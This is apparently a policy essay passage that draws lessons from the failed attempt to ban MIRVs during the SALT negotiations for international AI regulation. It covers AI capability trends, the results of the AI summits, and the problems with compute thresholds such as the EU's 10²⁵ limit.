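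The best time to ban MIRVs had already passed. The United States began testing them in August 1968 and deployed the first in June 1970. According to *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016), a history based on American records, satellites or radar could probably have monitored a ban on flight tests. But once a country had finished testing, others could no longer tell a missile with MIRVs from an ordinary one without inspecting it.

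Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, proposed in 1969 that both sides "stop where we are", which would have banned MIRVs. President Richard Nixon did not let him present the idea to the Soviet delegation. In 1970 the United States proposed a ban on testing and deployment but demanded inspections. Kieninger concludes that Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, added this condition so that Moscow would refuse. The Soviet Union, which had not yet tested a MIRV, countered by proposing a ban on production and deployment that would have allowed testing.

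When the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT I, the White House estimated that the permitted American missiles would carry about 5,900 warheads, compared with 3,700 on the Soviet side. The Soviet Union started deploying MIRVs, which let one missile carry several warheads aimed at different targets, in 1974. It then added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles, and both countries' arsenals eventually passed 10,000 warheads. Soviet missiles were also larger and could carry heavier warheads. According to the US Department of Defense's official history, a couple of hundred of them could have destroyed America's most accurate land-based missiles in a surprise attack. Washington had expected MIRVs to strengthen its position, but its monopoly on them lasted only about four years.

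In December 1974 Kissinger told reporters he wished he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully". Michael Krepon, a historian of arms control, argues in Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016) that everyone involved knew what would follow, and that both governments wanted to keep their freedom of action. Kissinger gave other reasons for going ahead with MIRVs in a later Time essay, *A New Approach to Arms Control*. He wrote that they were the one new offensive weapon Congress had funded, and that Moscow had ignored American hints about a ban.

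It is uncertain whether a ban on MIRVs was available in 1969. William Hyland, a close aide to Kissinger, called the refusal to ban them the key decision of SALT I but doubted that Nixon could have won over both the Pentagon and Moscow. Waiting did make the terms worse for the United States. In 1974 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, offered a ceiling of 1,000 MIRVed missiles, which Washington considered too high. The 1979 SALT II agreement allowed 1,200, according to Time's *The Detente Dilemma*.

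The United States and Russia finally agreed to ban MIRVs on land-based missiles in START II, which they signed in January 1993. The US Senate approved the treaty in 1996. Russia's parliament did not approve it until 2000, and only on the condition that the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences stayed in force. The United States left the 1972 treaty in June 2002, and Russia abandoned START II the next day, so the ban never took effect. By 2014 the United States had voluntarily reduced its land-based missiles to one warhead each, but Russia still deploys land-based MIRVs.

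### Yearly meetings and faster models

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, records how long skilled people need to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software. A model's time horizon is the length, in human working time, of the tasks it completes half the time. The table uses figures from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (both 2026), and each model came out before or around the time of the meeting.

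| Meeting | Result on safety limits | Model | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | A shared warning of serious harm | GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes |
| Paris, February 2025 | No thresholds | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | No thresholds | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
| Geneva, July 2026 | Discussion only | Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours |

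METR's time horizon grew about two-hundredfold between the Bletchley and New Delhi summits, though the exact numbers are uncertain. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which reduced the results for recent models by up to 20%. METR also considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the series can no longer show how quickly the newest models are improving.

The UN panel cites a doubling time of four to seven months for the length of certain software tasks that a model can handle. At that rate, the length would grow three to eightfold in the year between two sessions of the Global Dialogue. The experts on autonomous weapons have until 2028, which would allow several more doublings.

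Progress is also rapid by other measures. The Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests, rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch estimates that the index has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. That is fast, given that GPT-4 and GPT-5 were 24 points apart, but the pace has been steady lately. Epoch estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. Spending on data centres has kept rising since then. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware (2026).

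In July, Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the UN telecommunications agency, the ITU, said binding global frameworks were essentially unachievable in the current political climate, Stokel-Walker reported. Technical standards may come sooner. The ITU adopted one for testing large AI models in March 2025, and a state-backed Chinese institute leads the work on putting such tests into practice. If governments wait for a treaty, standards bodies may decide how to measure dangerous capabilities before one is agreed.

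Rules do not always have to change as quickly as the technology they govern. If governments prohibited developers from releasing models that could help a novice make a biological weapon, they could keep the same prohibition as new models appeared and would mainly have to update the tests for that ability.

### The risk of fixing the wrong target

Some people instead see rapid progress as a reason for governments to wait, because a rule written today may regulate the wrong thing. Compute thresholds are good evidence for this view. The EU settled on a threshold of 10²⁵ operations in December 2023, when only a few models had used that much in training. By mid-2025 Epoch had counted more than 30, so a threshold meant for the most advanced models was starting to cover fairly ordinary ones.

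It also missed an important one. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which rivalled leading American models in mathematics and programming. The company trained the underlying model, V3, on 14.8 trillion tokens, or word fragments, and used 37 billion of the model's parameters for each. A common rule of thumb, six operations per parameter per token, gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

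Training DeepSeek's V3 took about a third of the computing set as the EU's threshold. Turning V3 into R1 took further training, but probably not enough to reach the threshold. Models like R1 also improve their answers by computing for longer when someone uses them, and a threshold based on training compute does not include that computation.

SALT I had a similar flaw. It limited launchers, which satellites could count, and the two sides competed on warheads instead. Smith had warned in 1969 that leaving weapons out of an agreement would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". A cap on training compute might also push companies towards more efficient training methods or using more compute when running their models. But waiting might not have produced a better rule for missiles, because a ban on MIRVs became harder to check with each year of testing.

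Governments can reduce this risk by making a rule easy to revise. The EU lets the European Commission change its threshold and add individual models that fall below it. A short trial period would also give states less reason to fight over the terms. A number in a global treaty would be harder to correct if every party had to agree, because countries that benefited from the old number could keep it in place, as happened with the climate convention's list of industrialised countries.
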